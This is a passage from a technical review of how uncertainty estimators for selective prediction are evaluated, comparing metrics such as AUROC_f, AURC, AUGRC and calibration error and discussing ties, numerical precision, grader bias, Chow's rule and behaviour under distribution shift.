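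If no scores tie, every pair is either reversed or in the right order, so refinement is the share of pairs in the right order, which is the same as AUROC_f. The two differ when scores tie, because AUROC_f counts a tied pair as half right and refinement doesn't count it as an error. An estimator that gives every prediction the same score therefore gets an AUROC_f of 0.5 but a perfect refinement of 1, so it is worth checking for ties before using refinement.

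Geifman and colleagues had tried to remove the effect of accuracy in another way, with excess AURC, which subtracts the AURC of a perfect ordering of the same predictions. It puts Gu and Hopkins's examples in the right order, with 0.106 for the first and 0.133 for the second (lower is better). But it still depends on accuracy. *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) shows this with two models that give every input the same score. Neither can rank its inputs, so a pure ranking measure should be the same for both, but excess AURC is 0.318 for the model with 20% accuracy and 0.178 for the model with 80% accuracy.

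On a large test set, the excess AURC of a score unrelated to correctness is about $-a\ln a$, where $a$ is the model's accuracy. This value is largest at an accuracy of about 37% and falls towards zero as accuracy approaches 100%. A low excess AURC from a very accurate model is therefore weak evidence that its uncertainty estimator is good.

### Methods that change which errors there are to find

AUROC_f ignores accuracy, which is an advantage when every estimator scores the same predictions. It becomes a problem when a method also changes the model, as dropout, ensembles and special training losses do. Jaeger and colleagues point out that each such method is then tested on a different set of errors, those of its own model. A method can therefore get a higher AUROC_f by adding errors that are easy to detect.

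Ding and colleagues demonstrated this with a network that classified CIFAR-10 images. Across 10,000 test images, they made the 300 least confident correct predictions wrong without changing any confidence score. The last two columns below follow from their figures.

| | Accuracy | AUROC_f | AURC × 100 | Excess AURC × 100 | AUGRC × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 95.3% | 0.937 | 0.438 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
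| With 300 more errors | 92.3% | 0.981 | 0.605 | 0.30 | 0.43 |

By AUROC_f and excess AURC, the sabotaged network is better. AURC and AUGRC correctly rank it as worse.

Galil and colleagues object that the example is artificial, since a network that changed its prediction would be unlikely to keep exactly the same confidence. That objection is fair. They also argue that if enough errors were added, the network's confidence would perfectly separate its right predictions from its wrong ones, which they regard as a real improvement. This isn't convincing, because no operator would gain by switching to the altered network. It makes at least as many errors as the original at every coverage level. It also can't answer any more inputs without error, because the same inputs score above the original network's most confident error.

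Their evidence from real models is more reassuring. Across 523 ImageNet classifiers, all using MaxProb, the rank correlation between AUROC_f and accuracy was only 0.03, and the model with the best AUROC_f had the fourth-best accuracy. So AUROC_f doesn't generally rank less accurate models higher, though it can still mislead in a particular comparison.

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ConfidNet beats Monte Carlo dropout by AUROC_f but loses to it by AURC. ConfidNet's developers reported the higher AUROC_f, and Jaeger and colleagues reproduced that result. But training with dropout also made the classifier more accurate, and dropout had the lower (better) AURC, at 5.23 versus 5.32 on CIFAR-10 and 67.0 versus 72.7 on CIFAR-100 (times 1000). ConfidNet was better at finding its own model's errors, but a system built on dropout would make fewer errors on the inputs it answered, averaged over coverage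 levels.

For methods that change training, Gu and Hopkins suggest reporting both refinement, which scores the ranking alone, and precision-recall area, which scores the ranking and the model together. The two measures largely agreed about these methods in their experiments. When they disagree, evaluators have to decide how much weight to give the model's accuracy.

The disagreement can also go in the opposite direction, with dropout doing worse on ranking alone. Galil and colleagues tested dropout with 30 runs on 11 ImageNet networks, and its AUROC_f was lower than MaxProb's on every network, by 0.7 to 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. Accuracy changed by at most 0.22 points, so changes in which predictions were wrong can explain little of this loss. However, they scored dropout by the entropy of its averaged output, and a different way of combining the runs might have done better.

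### Combining accuracy and ranking in AUGRC

AUGRC combines the two by a simple formula. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, start from what they call generalized risk, which is the number of wrong answers the system shows divided by the number of all inputs, including those it declines. AUGRC is the area under the curve of generalized risk against coverage. If each prediction is simply right or wrong and acc is the model's accuracy,

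$$
\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC}_f)\cdot \text{acc}\,(1-\text{acc}) + \tfrac12(1-\text{acc})^2 .
$$

AUGRC is the chance that, of two inputs drawn at random, the first gets a wrong prediction and a higher score than the second. If the second input's score is the threshold, the system shows this error. The formula's first term covers cases where the second input's prediction is right. The other term covers cases where both predictions are wrong, and the first input has the higher score in half of these. AUGRC runs from 0 to 0.5, and a random ordering gives an AUGRC of half the model's error rate.

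Suppose one method has an accuracy of 0.90 and an AUROC_f of 0.80, while another has an accuracy of 0.85 and an AUROC_f of 0.90. The second is clearly better at ranking. Their scores are

$$
0.20 \times 0.90 \times 0.10 + \tfrac12 (0.10)^2 = 0.018 + 0.005 = 0.023,
$$

$$
0.10 \times 0.85 \times 0.15 + \tfrac12 (0.15)^2 \approx 0.013 + 0.011 = 0.024.
$$

The first method scores slightly better on AUGRC, so the ranking reverses. Near that method's values, raising accuracy by one percentage point improves AUGRC about as much as raising AUROC_f by three points.

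When two estimators score the same predictions, accuracy is fixed, so AUGRC and AUROC_f always rank them in the same order. This applies to any comparison between MaxProb and a calibrator on the same model.

### AURC or AUGRC?

The five-question example at the start shows how AURC and AUGRC can disagree. Estimator A ranked the answers C C X X C, and estimator B ranked them C X C C X. Each puts four of the six pairs in the right order, so both have an AUROC_f of 4/6. Since the answers are the same, both have an AUGRC of 0.16, but A's AURC is 0.247 and B's is 0.297. The two measures disagree because an error's position in the ranking affects them differently.

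| Position of the error | Added to AURC | Added to AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (most confident) | 0.457 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.257 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.157 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.090 | 0.06 |
| 5 (least confident) | 0.040 | 0.02 |

AUGRC's penalty for an error grows in equal steps as the error moves up the confidence ranking, while AURC's grows much faster near the top. With 10,000 test inputs, AURC penalizes an error in the most confident position about 14 times as much as one in the middle, while AUGRC penalizes it only twice as much. These figures follow from the weights derived by Zhou and colleagues.

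Jaeger and colleagues recommended AURC because it works with any confidence score and combines accuracy and ranking without anyone having to choose the weights. It also averages the error rate among the answers the system shows, which operators care about.

Traub and colleagues accept that selective risk is the right figure for a system with a fixed threshold. A patient whose scan the system has accepted wants to know how often accepted scans are wrong. They object to averaging it over thresholds, because each selective risk describes only the inputs accepted at that threshold and ignores the rest. At very low coverage, one error among a handful of accepted predictions produces a huge risk, which then enters the average at full weight. As a result, AURC can get worse when accuracy and ranking both improve. (Jaeger, Lüth and Bungert worked on both papers, so this is partly a group revising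 its own advice.)

Traub and colleagues found such a case on CIFAR-10. DeepGamblers with its abstention score had higher accuracy and better ranking than Monte Carlo dropout with its entropy score, yet dropout had the better AURC. This was largely because of four very confident errors among the 446 that the DeepGamblers model made. The images behind the most confident errors were ambiguous or mislabeled. When an image is mislabeled, AURC may give its heaviest penalty to a correct prediction.

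They then re-evaluated 13 confidence scores from the FD-Shifts benchmark on six datasets. The top three changed on five of the six in-domain test sets. Rankings under each measure were stable across 500 resampled versions of each test set, so the changes are unlikely to be due to chance in which test images were chosen.

The differences are smaller than that result suggests. In the table for the original test sets, the top method, or group of tied methods, is the same under both measures on all six in-domain datasets. Most of the changes are among methods that were already close. For example, when the measure changes, dropout with averaged softmax beats MaxProb in-domain on five of the six datasets instead of all six. It loses the sixth by 6.89 to 6.86 (times 1000), which is a tie for most purposes.

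The large reversals between datasets remain under AUGRC, where lower is better. On the CAMELYON tissue slides, DeepGamblers scores 3.46 in-domain, far better than MaxProb's 8.13, but on slides from another hospital it scores 124, worse than MaxProb's 91.3. ConfidNet still beats MaxProb on both CAMELYON tests but does much worse on the iWildCam animal photos, scoring 82.0 against MaxProb's 48.0. Traub and colleagues also find that none of the methods consistently beats MaxProb, so the main finding from FD-Shifts doesn't depend on AURC.

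AUGRC seems the better summary when nobody knows how the system will be used, especially if the labels are noisy. But it also weights some coverage levels more heavily than others. Generalized risk is selective risk multiplied by coverage, so a 20% error rate among answers at 10% coverage counts the same as a 2% error rate at full coverage. AUGRC therefore gives little weight to selective risk at 10% coverage, where a cautious operator may want to run the system. In the five-question example, AURC reflects A's advantage for an operator who can't accept any wrong answers, while AUGRC scores the two as equal.

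AURC's heavy weight on confident errors is harder to defend as an estimate of harm. The weight comes from averaging over coverage levels, not from measuring how much harm confident errors do. If they are especially harmful in some application, it would be better to estimate that harm and build it into the loss.

Small test sets make the problem worse. Zhou and colleagues prove that AURC measured on a finite sample is generally a biased estimate of its value on unlimited data, though the bias shrinks toward zero as the sample grows.

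### When the operator has a target

An average over all coverage levels is unnecessary for a system with a known error limit. Galil and colleagues conclude from their study of 523 classifiers that the right measure depends on the task. In their example, two models predict whether a share price will rise, fall or stay level. The first is right 95% of the time and gives every prediction a confidence of 0.95. The second is right only 40% of the time, but gives its right predictions a confidence of 0.6 and its wrong ones 0.4.

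| Measure | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC_f (higher is better) | 0.5 | 1 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.025 | 0.18 |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0 | 0.4 |
| Coverage with no errors allowed | 0% | 40% |
| Coverage with 5% errors allowed | 100% | 40% |

(Galil and colleagues give 0.12 for the second model's AURC, but the definition gives 0.23. The order is the same either way.)

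They consider the second model superior, because an investor could act on 40% of its predictions without any risk. It is better for an investor who can't tolerate a 5% error rate, but one who can would get more than twice as many usable predictions from the first model. The first model scores better on both AURC and AUGRC, and neither metric shows that the second makes no errors on that 40% of its predictions.

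The same thing happens with real classifiers. EfficientNet-V2-XL has better accuracy and AURC than the vision transformer ViT-B/32-SAM. But EfficientNet-V2-XL doesn't reach 95% accuracy on ImageNet at any coverage level, while the transformer exceeds it at every coverage below 50%. An operator who needed 95% accuracy and chose between them by AURC would pick the model that can't reach it.

When a system must meet a required accuracy or coverage, Galil and colleagues recommend reporting the coverage it achieves at that accuracy, or its selective risk at that coverage. If the operator knows only a range of coverages, they suggest averaging selective risk over that range. Traub and colleagues similarly suggest a partial AUGRC.

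### Calibration error measures something else

Some comparisons also rank methods by calibration error. The usual version sorts predictions into $m$ bins by confidence and compares the accuracy in each bin with the average confidence:

$$
\text{ECE} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{|B_j|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_j) - \text{confidence}(B_j)\bigr| ,
$$

where $|B_j|$ is the number of predictions in bin $j$. This is the right kind of measure when the system must always answer and people will act on the stated probability, as with a weather forecast, but it doesn't measure how well the scores rank predictions.

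Galil and colleagues found that good ranking and good calibration went together only loosely across their classifiers, with a rank correlation of −0.44 between AUROC_f and calibration error. The direction of the relation differed between model families. Among 33 ResNets, the correlation was −0.74, so models that ranked better were usually better calibrated too. Among 28 XCiT transformers, it was +0.76, so better ranking came with worse calibration. Someone who chose an XCiT model for its low calibration error would probably get one of the worse ones for selective prediction.

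Binning can also hide large errors. Ding and colleagues examined a CIFAR-10 classifier whose predictions between 90% and 100% confidence had an average gap of only about 2% between confidence and accuracy. Yet predictions between 90% and 91% confidence were right only half the time. The average gap was small because most predictions in the bin were close to 100% confidence and well calibrated. An operator who relied on that average to set a threshold at 0.9 would accept many bad predictions near the threshold.

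Although ranking and calibration are different goals, a calibration method can change the ranking. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one constant. This never changes the predicted class, but with three or more classes it can change which of two inputs has the higher MaxProb. Suppose one input has class probabilities of 0.60, 0.40 and 0, and another has 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21, so the first has the higher MaxProb. Dividing the logits by 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to one, which changes the first input's MaxProb to 0.69 and the second's to 0.79.

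In Galil and colleagues' tests, temperature scaling raised AUROC_f for most classifiers and lowered it for some. The gains came mainly when the fitted constant was below 1, as in this example. A study that applies temperature scaling to a new method but not to MaxProb could therefore credit the new method with an improvement that MaxProb would also have gained from scaling.

### Rounding errors and ties

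MaxProb can also lose because computer arithmetic has limited precision. When one logit is far above the others, the highest probability is so close to 1 that the computer stores it as exactly 1. With 32-bit numbers, this happens once the top logit leads by about 17. All predictions beyond that point get the same score, so MaxProb can't rank them against each other. Jaeger and colleagues noticed the problem when their results got worse after they stored logits as 16-bit numbers to save disk space. They then found that 32-bit numbers weren't precise enough either.

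| MaxProb on CIFAR-10 | 16-bit | 32-bit | 64-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AURC × 1000, vision transformer | 7.61 | 3.48 | 0.95 |
| AURC × 1000, convolutional network | 8.35 | 5.62 | 5.62 |
| AUROC_f, vision transformer | 0.693 | 0.859 | 0.949 |

The transformer's predictions are the same in all three columns, with an accuracy of 98.8%. Going from 32-bit to 64-bit precision cuts its AURC by almost three quarters. The convolutional network, which is less confident, hardly benefits.

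Changing the numerical precision can reverse a comparison. Mahalanobis distance had an AURC of 1.48 with the transformer on CIFAR-10, so it would beat MaxProb at 32-bit precision and lose to it at 64-bit. The same happens on BREEDS, a set of object categories drawn from ImageNet, with an estimator that uses the highest logit directly, without applying the softmax. That estimator scored 3.49, while MaxProb scored 4.56 at 32-bit precision and 1.89 at 64-bit.

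The problem is probably worst for accurate, confident models, because more of their probabilities round to 1. Studies that used 32-bit softmax values with such models may have underrated MaxProb. Jaeger and colleagues recommend converting the logits to 64-bit numbers before the softmax, or applying temperature scaling first. Either fix takes little computation, so it seems worth rerunning an old comparison with one of them before concluding that a new method is better.

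Programs that compute AURC also handle ties differently. Code from Geifman and colleagues puts tied predictions on the curve one at a time in an arbitrary order, which adds noise. Code from ConfidNet's developers sets the risk to zero below the lowest coverage the method can reach. This gives an undeserved advantage to a method that assigns many predictions the same top score, because the method can't select a small subset of them and the code treats that stretch of the curve as error-free. Code from Jaeger and colleagues moves along the curve one distinct score at a time and keeps the last measured risk down to zero coverage.

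### Biased graders of generated text

It's usually clear whether a predicted image label is right, but researchers often use an automatic grader, such as a word-overlap score or another language model, to judge generated text. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) argues that a grader can favour some estimators over others if its mistakes and their confidence scores are related to the same feature of the answer. The paper's main example is length, which it describes as the most severe of these biases and says already affects benchmarks.

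Suppose a model gives 100 short answers and 100 long ones, and 70 of each are right. An estimator gives every short answer a high score and every long answer a low score. These scores carry no information about which answers are right, so the estimator's true AUROC_f is 0.5. Now suppose the grader marks half of the right long answers as wrong, perhaps because the extra words reduce their overlap with a short reference answer. The grader then counts 70 short answers and 35 long ones as right. Measured against the grader's labels, the uninformative estimator has an AUROC_f of 0.68.

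A larger test set wouldn't fix this, because the grader would make the same kind of mistake on the new answers. If the grader were too generous to long answers instead, the same estimator would score below 0.5. Grading mistakes unrelated to the confidence score pull every estimator's AUROC_f towards 0.5, which makes good estimators look worse but doesn't favour one over another.

Sequence probability tends to fall as answers get longer, so its measured performance probably depends on how the grader treats long answers. A grader that is too harsh on them would make the method look better than it is, and one that is too lenient would make it look worse. Estimators that correct for length should be less affected.

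*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* hypothesizes that features other than length cause similar problems, but does not measure this effect. If a language model states its own confidence and another model grades the answer, both might respond to the same vocabulary or writing style. That would be harder to detect than a length bias, because researchers may not know which feature to check.

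The grader may also explain some of the reversals in Vashurin and colleagues' benchmark, such as the change of winner on French-to-English translations when AlignScore replaced COMET. The two measures assess different aspects of a translation, so the change doesn't prove that either is biased. But AlignScore checks whether two texts agree in content, and some agreement scores use a language inference model for much the same purpose. If both kinds of model make mistakes on the same sentences, those agreement scores would get an unfair advantage.

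Length bias is easier to test for. In the example with 200 answers, computing AUROC_f separately for short and long answers brings it back to 0.5 in both groups. People can also grade a sample of the answers to check whether the automatic grader makes more mistakes on long ones.

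## Why does an estimator that works on one task fail on another?

If we knew the true probability of every possible answer, ranking inputs by the probability of their most likely answer would be best on every task that counts errors. Chow (1970) described this rule in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*. In practice, the best estimator varies from task to task because the probabilities are only estimates, operators care about different losses, and the data change.

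### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1 and an abstention costs $d$, somewhere between 0 and 1. Let $p_k(x)$ be the true probability that answer $k$ is right for input $x$. Giving the most probable answer has an expected cost of $1-\max_k p_k(x)$, so the system should answer when

$$
\max_k p_k(x) \ge 1-d .
$$

With $d = 0.2$, it answers whenever the top probability is at least 0.8. Changing $d$ moves the threshold but doesn't change the order of the inputs, so the same ranking is best at every coverage level. If a system answered an input with a top probability of 0.7 and declined one with 0.8, swapping the two would keep coverage the same and lower the expected number of errors.

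Chow also showed how to calculate the error rate from the rejection rate. If lowering the threshold from 0.70 to 0.69 means the model answers another 2% of inputs, about 30.5% of those answers will be wrong, which adds 0.61 percentage points to the share of all inputs answered wrongly. Adding up such steps gives the whole error curve without any labels, provided the probabilities are right.

Even this ranking leaves errors among the answers. If ten inputs each have a top probability of 0.7, about three of the answers will be wrong, and no score computed from the inputs can show which three. Another score might do better on a particular test set by luck, but not on average.

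In practice nobody has the true probabilities. Since only their order matters, *On Discriminative Learning of Prediction Uncertainty* (2019) trains a score to preserve that order without estimating the probabilities. A correct order is a weaker requirement than correct probabilities, but it still has to hold across all kinds of input. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

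Suppose a classifier of satellite images is right 75% of the time when it predicts "forest" with 90% confidence, and 85% of the time when it predicts "water" with 85% confidence. A single confidence threshold of 88% keeps these forest predictions and rejects the water predictions, even though the water predictions are more accurate. Setting a separate threshold for each class can correct this, and it improved the trade-off between accuracy and coverage on real remote-sensing images. But fitting the thresholds requires labelled data, and they may not work in another region, where the classifier may be overconfident about water instead.

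### Two inputs are enough

The same confidence score can rank a model's answers well on one dataset and badly on another. Suppose a model calls two pairs of questions duplicates. The questions in pair *a* share nearly all their words, those in pair *b* share about half, and the score ranks *a* above *b*. On ordinary data, the model is right about *a* and wrong about *b*, so this ranking is the best possible. On data where changing the word order changes the meaning, the model is wrong about *a* and right about *b*, so the same ranking is the worst possible.

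| | AURC when the model errs on *b* | AURC when the model errs on *a* |
|---|---|---|
| Score that ranks *a* first | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Score that ranks *b* first | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Neither score dominates, and both average 0.5. The example requires the score to stay the same while the errors move. Retraining a model usually changes MaxProb, but testing the same trained model on new data doesn't change the score for a given input. The out-of-domain and adversarial tests on language tasks are of this second kind. The example doesn't show how often errors move in this way. If most real tasks resemble the first column, ranking *a* first is still a sensible default.

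A change in the mix of inputs does less harm than a change in which answers are right. A score that ranks every input by its true chance of a right answer stays optimal when some inputs become more common, because the swapping argument doesn't depend on how common they are. But an imperfect score that is better than another on one mix can be worse on a different mix. Suppose that, given one right and one wrong answer, score P orders them correctly 90% of the time on news articles and 60% on tweets, while score Q does so 80% and 75% of the time. P is better on news and Q is better on tweets, even though no individual input has changed.

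### Matching the score to the loss

Chow's rule in this form assigns the same loss to every wrong answer. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, prove more generally that a system minimizes its average loss over all coverage levels by answering inputs in order of expected loss, from lowest to highest.

Let $c_i$ be the expected loss of the prediction on input $i$, and let the system answer the inputs in some order $\pi$. After $k$ answers, the expected selective risk is the average of the first $k$ losses. Averaging this over all coverage levels gives

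$$
\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}c_{\pi(j)}
=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}w_j\,c_{\pi(j)},
\qquad w_j=\sum_{k=j}^{n}\frac1k .
$$

Apart from the factor $1/n$, the $w_j$ are the rank weights that AURC gives to errors, so earlier positions count more. If an input with a higher expected loss comes before one with a lower expected loss, swapping them gives the higher loss the smaller weight and reduces the total. The total is therefore smallest when the inputs are in order of increasing expected loss. With expected losses of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, this order gives an average of 0.21 and the reverse order gives 0.46.

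The proof requires only that the weights decrease with position, so it also holds for AUGRC. AURC and AUGRC can differ on which of two imperfect rankings is better, but the same ranking is ideal under both.

The right score therefore depends on the loss. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class. Brier loss adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. If the predicted probabilities $p_k$ are correct, the expected losses are

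$$
\text{zero-one: } 1-\max_k p_k, \qquad
\text{Brier: } 1-\sum_k p_k^2, \qquad
\text{log: } -\sum_k p_k\log p_k .
$$

MaxProb gives the best order for zero-one loss, which counts errors, and entropy gives the best order for log loss. The two can disagree:

| Predicted probabilities | Expected zero-one loss | Expected Brier loss | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.23 |
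| 0.55, 0.45, 0, 0, 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

An operator who wants few wrong answers should answer the input in the top row first, but one who shows doctors the full list of probabilities and judges it by log loss should start with the input in the bottom row.

Unequal losses can also reverse the order in which predictions should be accepted. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (2023) gives the general form of Chow's rule, which is to abstain when the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from abstaining. Suppose missing a tumour has a loss of 10 and a false alarm has a loss of 1. Calling a scan healthy when there is an 8% chance of a tumour has an expected loss of 0.8. Reporting a tumour that has a 60% chance of being real has an expected loss of 0.4. MaxProb ranks the healthy verdict higher, at 92% against 60%, although its expected loss is twice as large.

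Hofman and colleagues tested the result with a random forest that predicts the type of tree cover from map data. The matching score gave the best rejection order for each of the three losses they used to measure performance. The advantage was clearest for zero-one loss. They caution that a matched score helps less when the probability estimates are poor.

Loss matching helps explain why MaxProb is hard to beat in tests that count errors. It also fits the image results of Pugnana and colleagues, where averaging the softmax confidence of an ensemble worked better than taking the entropy for avoiding errors, but worse for declining random pixels. But it can't explain why dropout beats MaxProb on one language dataset and loses to it on another, since both tests count errors.

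### Ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs

Researchers often divide uncertainty by its source. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data. For example, a smudged digit might be a 4 or a 9, and more training images won't resolve the ambiguity. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model hasn't learned, so more data can reduce it.

With an ensemble of $M$ networks, it is possible to estimate both. Let $\theta^m$ be the list of class probabilities from network $m$, let $\bar\theta$ be the average of these lists, and let $H$ be entropy. Then

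$$
\underbrace{H(\bar\theta)}_{\text{total}}
=\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m H(\theta^m)}_{\text{aleatoric}}
+\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m \mathrm{KL}(\theta^m\,\|\,\bar\theta)}_{\text{epistemic}} .
$$

The KL divergence measures how far each network's probabilities are from the average, so the epistemic term (also called mutual information) is large when the networks disagree. The table shows three cases with two networks and two classes.

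| Probability of class 1 from each network | MaxProb of the average | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 1.00 and 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

A system that abstains to avoid errors should treat the last two rows alike, because both averaged predictions are 50/50. Ranking by epistemic uncertainty alone would put the middle row's 50/50 prediction level with the 95% prediction above it. Hofman and colleagues conclude that total uncertainty is the right criterion for selective prediction, and they question the common use of rejection curves to judge measures of aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty.

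Detecting unfamiliar inputs calls for something else, since a familiar input can be ambiguous. In another experiment, Hofman and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested how well three measures of epistemic uncertainty separated its images from those of other datasets. These are the AUROC figures for an ensemble, where 0.5 is chance:

| Unfamiliar images | Mutual information (log loss) | Brier version | Zero-one version |
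|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.860 | 0.852 | 0.762 |
| Places365 | 0.856 | 0.846 | 0.758 |
| SVHN | 0.872 | 0.868 | 0.776 |

The order was the same with dropout and with a Laplace approximation. Zero-one loss is the right choice for rejecting errors, but it gave the worst measure here because its epistemic version is zero whenever all the networks pick the same top class. If one network gives that class a probability of 99% and another gives it 55%, the zero-one version is zero, while mutual information is 0.17.

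These figures compare epistemic measures only with each other, so they don't show that epistemic uncertainty is the best way to detect unfamiliar images. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024) also tested total and aleatoric measures in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, and an epistemic measure was best on only one of 16 pairings of familiar and unfamiliar image datasets. They suggest this may be because the datasets contain little noise. If familiar images are rarely ambiguous, evenly spread probabilities are a sign that an image is unfamiliar.

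The result changed again on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Epistemic measures were better at intermediate levels of corruption, but the measures were about equally good at the strongest level. So even for detecting unfamiliar inputs, the best measure depends on how the inputs differ from the training data.

The best uncertainty score also depends on which model gives the answer. Schweighofer and colleagues trained ensembles of ten networks and took answers from either one network or the average of all ten. They measured the area under the accuracy-rejection curve on a 100-point scale, using only the part of the curve where the model answers at least half the inputs. For averaged answers, a score designed for the average reached 90.30 and one designed for a single network reached 89.46. For the single network's answers, the two scores were nearly equal, at 88.22 and 88.24.

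The dropout results on language tasks differ in the same way. Gu and Hopkins scored the answers from an ordinary run, while Varshney and colleagues seem to have scored answers combined from several runs.

### When every run makes the same mistake

Dropout and ensembles catch errors partly through disagreement among their predictions. If seven of ten networks choose one answer and three choose another, the average probability of the chosen answer falls and the system may abstain. But if all ten have learned that sentences with the same words mean the same thing, they will all make the same mistake on a pair with scrambled words, and total and epistemic uncertainty will both be low. Dropout may be especially prone to this because all its runs come from one trained network.

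Shared mistakes only partly explain the adversarial results of Varshney and colleagues. With thirty runs, dropout did worse than MaxProb for five of the six models, by up to 1.7 points of AURC (times 100), and better only for the SQuAD model. If the runs had simply agreed with the ordinary network, dropout would have made almost no difference, so shared mistakes can explain why it failed to help but not why it usually did harm.

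Varshney and colleagues suggest that the individual runs were inaccurate. This may be the cause, but the ordinary network was also inaccurate on these inputs, so the runs would have to be even less accurate or be confident about the wrong inputs. Alternatively, averaging may remove random variation and leave the misleading signal from the shortcut. This would be most harmful where confidence already ranks answers worse than chance, and the three largest losses did occur on the three models with an adversarial AURC above 50.

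But if averaging were the cause, more dropout runs should have made the results worse. Going from 10 runs to 30 improved adversarial AURC for five of the six models, by up to 0.29 points, and made almost no difference for the sixth. These changes are small and come from a single training run per model, so they are weak evidence either way. A better test would use the dropout runs only to score the ordinary network's answers, as Gu and Hopkins did on in-domain data. This would show whether dropout harms the ranking or just the answers.

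The SQuAD exception may have to do with the number of possible answers. When a task has two labels, all runs that get an input wrong must give the same wrong answer. A question-answering model can choose many stretches of a passage, so runs that get the answer wrong may disagree with each other, which would lower the average confidence. This explanation is hard to check until the adversarial question-answering set is identified.

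### Challenge sets and optimised attacks

The term "adversarial" covers two kinds of test that place different demands on a confidence score. HANS and PAWS are challenge sets, built around a weakness that many models are likely to share. They give every model the same inputs, without adjusting them to raise a particular model's confidence.

An optimised attack uses the model itself to find inputs that make it fail. The fast gradient sign method, for instance, changes an image $x$ to

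$$
x' = x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x L\right),
$$

where $L$ is the model's loss on the correct label and $\varepsilon$ limits the change to each pixel. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps of this kind and keeps the image within the allowed distance of the original. Each step is meant to move probability away from the right answer. If the attack continues after the prediction has changed, the wrong answer's probability can keep rising, and MaxProb rises with it.

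A method can therefore do well on one kind of test and badly on the other. An attack designed for one network may not fool the rest of an ensemble. The networks' disagreement would then reveal the attack, but it would not reveal a shortcut that all of them have learned. An attacker can also target the whole ensemble or the confidence score, so detecting an attack designed for a single network is weak evidence of security.

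### When accuracy falls below one half

Confidence can become misleading on a two-class task. Suppose a model sorts its inputs into five equal groups, with confidences of 95%, 85%, 75%, 65% and 55%. Its accuracy in each group matches its confidence, so its overall accuracy is 75%. If the system answers the most confident group first and then adds the others in order of confidence, AURC is 0.15, compared with 0.25 for a random order.

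Now suppose the feature behind the predictions comes to indicate the opposite answer, as word overlap does when someone has scrambled the words. The group with 95% confidence is now right 5% of the time, the next is right 15% of the time, and so on. Overall accuracy falls to 25%. AURC rises to 0.85, which is worse than the 0.75 a random order would give. The best order is now the reverse of the model's, with the least confident group answered first, and would give 0.65.

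How poor an accuracy below 50% is depends on the number of classes. A model with 40% accuracy has learned a great deal on a 1,000-class task, but does worse than guessing on a two-class task with equal numbers of each class. On the two-class task, its average confidence must also be too high, because the higher of two probabilities is never below 50%.

A model with low accuracy can still rank its answers well. If a two-class model is right on 60% of the more confident half of its answers and 20% of the other half, its accuracy is only 40%, but its more confident answers are more likely to be right. An operator needs some labelled examples from the new source to tell whether the ranking is good.

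### Calibrators can learn the wrong lesson

A calibrator trained on labelled examples can learn patterns that MaxProb misses, but those patterns may hold for only one dataset. Varshney and colleagues' calibrator nearly halved in-domain AURC on the dialogue dataset DNLI, where the model's accuracy was 0.94 for entailment, 0.91 for contradiction and 0.76 for neutral. The calibrator's inputs included the predicted label, so it could learn to assign lower confidence to neutral predictions.

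The predicted label is a strong signal on its own. If the model predicted each label equally often, answering the entailment predictions first, then the contradictions and then the neutrals, in random order within each label, would give an AURC (times 100) of about 7.8. A fully random order would give about 13, and MaxProb scored 7.36.

The same calibrator was only slightly better than MaxProb out of domain and slightly worse on adversarial data, so the signal was of little use in either setting. Neutral predictions need not be the least reliable. A shortcut based on shared words, for example, could make entailment predictions the least reliable on a challenge set.

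Kamath and colleagues had more success when they included some unfamiliar data in the calibrator's training. For each trial, they chose two datasets other than SQuAD. They trained the calibrator on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 questions from the first dataset, the "known" out-of-domain data, then tested it on a mix of SQuAD questions and questions from the second, the "unknown" data. They averaged the results over all 20 pairs of datasets.

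| Method | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| MaxProb after adding the known data to the model's training | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and known data | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ordering | 74.9% | 66.6% |

At 80% accuracy, the calibrator gained 7.9 percentage points over MaxProb, and most of that gain didn't require out-of-domain data. Training the calibrator only on SQuAD gained 5.5 points, and adding the known out-of-domain data gained another 2.4.

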